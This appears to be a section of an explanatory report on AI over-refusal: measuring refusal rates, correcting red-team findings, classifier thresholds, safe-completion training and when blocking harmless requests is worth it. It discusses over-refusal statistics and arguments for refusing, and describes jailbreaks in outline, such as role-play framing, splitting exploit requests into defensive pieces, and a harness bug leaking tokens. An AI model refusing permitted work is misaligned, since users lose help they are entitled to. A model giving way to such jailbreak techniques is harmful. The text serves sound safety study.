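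The test requests should include some that resemble the false positives, some that resemble the real failures and some that resemble neither, because an overall average could hide damage limited to one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 7%, the researchers would need roughly 2,200 harmless requests per copy, far more than XSTest has. Since over-refusal in the *Manacá* runs varied by more than 15 percentage points without a clear pattern, they should also train each copy several times before attributing a difference to the false positives.

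## Correcting real failures without refusing harmless requests

Developers can limit the side effects of a correction without waiting for that experiment. When a red team finds a real failure, they can work through four steps:

1. Confirm the finding and work out which part of the system failed.
2. Write harmless requests that resemble the harmful one, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Correct the model or its filters, using the remaining harmless requests alongside the attacks.
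4. Measure how often the system helps with new harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both before and after the correction. The harmless ones should include the requests set aside and a sample of ordinary traffic.

Suppose a model explains how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products when a user frames the request as a role-play. One similar but harmless request could keep the role-play but have the character warn a neighbour never to mix those products. Another could drop the role-play and ask what to do after mixing them by accident. If the corrected model refuses the first, it has probably learned to refuse role-play, while refusing the second probably means it has learned to avoid the subject. Developers can use either result to decide what kind of example to add.

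Measuring a low refusal rate takes many requests. To be fairly confident that a model refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, a team needs to see it answer about 3,000 in a row, because a model that refuses 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of doing that. Detecting a small increase in refusals therefore requires a large sample of traffic, though a few hundred hand-written harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can reveal a severe one.

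### Finding out what failed

A real failure can have a different cause from the obvious one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked a version of Claude that had classifiers checking its inputs and outputs. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almevery harmful request in a subject. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) afterwards. Making the classifier stricter would have blocked more harmless requests without fixing the error.

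Other findings turn out to be behaviour the developer allows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce known software exploits. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in one of them the model had only identified and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy permits.

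In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that were defensive or educational on their own, such as a fix and a test for the fix. Six produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers needed a second, weaker model to finish the attack. These cases are harder to classify because some of Fable 5.1's answers ended up in a working exploit, but a classifier that blocked such requests would also block ordinary programming. Anthropic was judging reports about its own product by its own policy, so another reviewer might have counted some of the ten as failures.

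### Tests of over-refusal

Two public tests helped make over-refusal a standard measurement. XSTest (2023) has 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 harmful ones in similar words. The harmful questions reveal when a model does well on the harmless set by answering everything. The developers of OR-Bench (2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound harmful.

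Researchers still use both tests, but each question in XSTest changes the measured refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points, so the test cannot measure rates of a fraction of a percent. Both tests have been public for years, and newer models may have trained on their questions. Anthropic's system cards now report results on the company's own set of requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless requests in that set concern sensitive subjects but deserve an answer.

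The next table gives the results from the Fable 5.1 card. "API" means the model on its own, as developers can use it, and "app" means Anthropic's claude.ai, which adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions).

| Model | Harmful requests helped, API | Harmful requests helped, app | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
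| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests but helped with more harmful ones than the other three models did. A developer who looked only at over-refusal would have called it the best of the four. The system prompt made every model more likely to refuse. It cut Fable 5.1's help with harmful requests by more than 90% and raised its refusals of harmless ones from zero to about 1 in 300.

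Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be false positives. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately graded such answers strictly, and notes that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. Training the model to refuse all such requests could remove advice that protects people.

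The refusal rates in the table are also lower than what Fable users experience, because Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that screen requests in the released product. Those classifiers can block many harmless questions that the model itself would answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. As an agent, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (ones that could serve attack or defence) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious tasks least often.

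### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers on examples generated from a written list of rules, or constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for both kinds of subject. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

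The classifiers' training data included new attacks generated by a language model, as well as ordinary harmless requests to keep the classifiers from flagging everything. One classifier checks the user's input. Another scores the answer after each token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

For the contest, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to that model's.

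The researchers designed this early version mainly for robustness, and it refused far more requests than later versions. They then trained new classifiers with a constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not trained on, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

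The strongest evidence of robustness comes from 3,000 hours of human attacks on the version that refused too much. The version with few extra refusals was tested with automated attacks instead.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate is small for one user, but it adds up to many refusals on a popular service. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with chemical weapons. The classifiers would cause about 38,000 extra refusals a day. Even if they caught 95 of the 100 dangerous requests, about 37,900 of the extra refusals would be of harmless requests.

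Anthropic announced a successor in January 2026 and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 5,000 refusals a day in this example. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 follow the same general approach and work in two stages to save computation. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. The results of both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked.

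### Moving the threshold or separating better

A classifier usually gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Retraining can instead push the scores of the two groups further apart, which can reduce both the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. After retraining, the mean for harmful requests rises to 4.

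| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Original | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Retrained | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold and retraining the classifier both reduce the misses to 2.3%, but lowering the threshold blocks seven times as many harmless requests as before. It does take effect immediately, while retraining takes time and new examples, and the developers have to test the new classifier against jailbreaks again.

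Anthropic chose a low threshold for blocking requests to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that they block. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It protects against jailbreaks because a technique that gets slightly past the threshold reaches only requests within the margin.

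At launch Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", and one of its managers told Fortune (2026) that the company was already working to improve them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not test Fable 5 fully because the safeguards led it to refuse some of their prompts or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

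### The return of Claude Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

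Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for this increase.

The researchers had made the model do something its safeguards were supposed to prevent, and Anthropic confirmed it. The extra refusals were a side effect of fixing this real failure, so checking the report more carefully would not have prevented them.

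People can still disagree about how much harm the failure could have done. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic describes the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison with publicly available models. If the comparison is right, the new classifier prevented little harm that attackers could not have done with other tools, and it interrupted programmers more often.

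A draft scale that Anthropic published after the model's return would take this into account. It rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily attackers could discover it

If the first rating is zero, the finding counts as informational, regardless of the other ratings. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but today every scanner can find it, so the same answer would rate zero. A developer could use such a scale to decide how many extra refusals a correction is worth, though Anthropic proposed it to decide how urgently to respond.

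### Reducing the extra refusals

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, before the June correction. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

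The two versions were about equally hard to break for an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times in each attempt. The improvement therefore does not seem to have weakened protection much, at least against this attacker.

Some of it came from changing the rules instead of applying them more accurately. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Some requests that counted as harmful in June were therefore acceptable in September. In model checking, this would be a change to the specification. Under the new rules, part of what the Amazon researchers reported might no longer count as a failure.

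The number of blocks kept changing with later models. Opus 5.5 has the same cybersecurity rules as Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily gave it a wider safety margin because it is more capable. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Goel reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2, from November 2026, has safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's but makes fewer unnecessary blocks.

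The biology safeguards went through a similar change. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, listed the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not report how often it missed them. The reduction could therefore reflect better separation of harmless requests from the rest, a higher threshold for flagging requests, or both.

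### Harmless examples framed like attacks

Developers who correct the model itself can add harmless requests that look like jailbreaks to the training data. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, this removed much of the over-refusal, but the choice of jailbreak prompts also mattered. The next table compares training on the half of the jailbreak prompts that had worked most often with training on a random half. Both training sets also included harmless look-alikes.

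| Model and jailbreak prompts | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, WildGuardMix | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
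| Random half | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on the hardest prompts protected both models better but made them refuse more harmless look-alikes. A team that trains on its most successful attacks may therefore need more harmless examples to balance them.

In Gupta and colleagues' table, WildGuardMix attacks on the larger model succeeded 3.2% of the time before training. After mixing, they succeeded 2.9% of the time with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half. On that test, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests and gained little or no safety. These results contradict the paper's claim that attack success after mixing stayed well below its starting level on all three safety tests.

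The way they collected the harmless examples may have limited the benefit. They gave the model each look-alike request four times and used one of its own answers as the training target. If the model refused all four times, they dropped the request, which removed about 9% of the look-alikes for the larger model. Those were probably the requests where it most needed correcting. A team could keep them by having a person or another model write the answers.

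The matched examples of Xue and colleagues, described in the previous section, differ from attacks in content. The look-alikes here share an attack's style, such as a long role-play. A model could learn from one kind and still fail on the other, so a team may need both.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Another way to reduce over-refusal is to judge whether the answer would be harmful rather than whether the request is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

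Two versions of a technical question about igniting a compound used in fireworks illustrate the problem. Both ask for the same information, but o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the technical figures even when asked the neutral version, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

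During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward. A refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives can get more, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

This rule tolerates small errors by the judge, but a clear false positive still causes over-refusal. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has h = 0.9, and a polite refusal has h = 0.4 and s = 1. If the judge correctly gives the answer s = 1, the answer earns 0.9 and the refusal earns 0.4. If the judge errs slightly and gives the answer 0.6, it earns 0.54 and still wins. But if the judge gives it 0.3, it earns only 0.27, and the model learns to refuse.

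Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two similar models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. In the controlled comparison, the method made responses to dual-use requests safer, while safety on harmless and malicious requests stayed similar. The researchers also report that its remaining failures were less severe and its responses more helpful.

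The helpfulness scores count only responses the grader considered safe, so each model's average covers a different set of responses. The scores also do not measure the share of harmless requests each model refused. GPT-5's response is more useful than "I can't help with that", but a fireworks technician who needs the figures would still not get them.

A developer can combine these remedies by training the model to give safe partial answers, adding look-alikes to its training data and putting a classifier in front of it for the most dangerous subjects. The published figures come from different models and tests, so they cannot show which remedy works best for a given amount of over-refusal.

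### When some over-refusal is worth accepting

For very severe harms, blocking many harmless requests can be the better choice. The earlier comparison of losses for findings also applies to single requests. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the loss from answering a harmful request, and F the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F / (M + F).

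If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, as it might be for a request to write an insult, it makes sense to block only requests with more than a 9% chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for its original biology safeguards. It judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher's requests can look like an attacker's. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who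 never ask about biology.

The argument is weaker when the answer is easy to find elsewhere. M should include only the extra harm that the answer makes possible, so a catastrophic subject does not justify blocking a fact found in standard textbooks. The probabilities are also very hard to estimate, because nobody can directly measure whether one request in a million comes from an attacker. And a developer can justify almost any refusal by assuming a large enough M.

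F is easy to underestimate too. A single blocked question may delay a user by a few minutes, but a biologist whose work consists of such questions cannot use the model at all. Security engineers who cannot get help may take longer to fix vulnerabilities. Users can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

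Developers can lower F by giving a weaker response instead of none. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, Opus 5 answers it, which is enough for many everyday questions but not for professional research.

Developers can also change p by checking who is asking. Anthropic's verification programmes give approved security and life-science professionals access to models with looser safeguards. A question about growing a virus is much less likely to be dangerous from a vetted vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, so the developer can answer the laboratory without lowering the threshold for everyone else.
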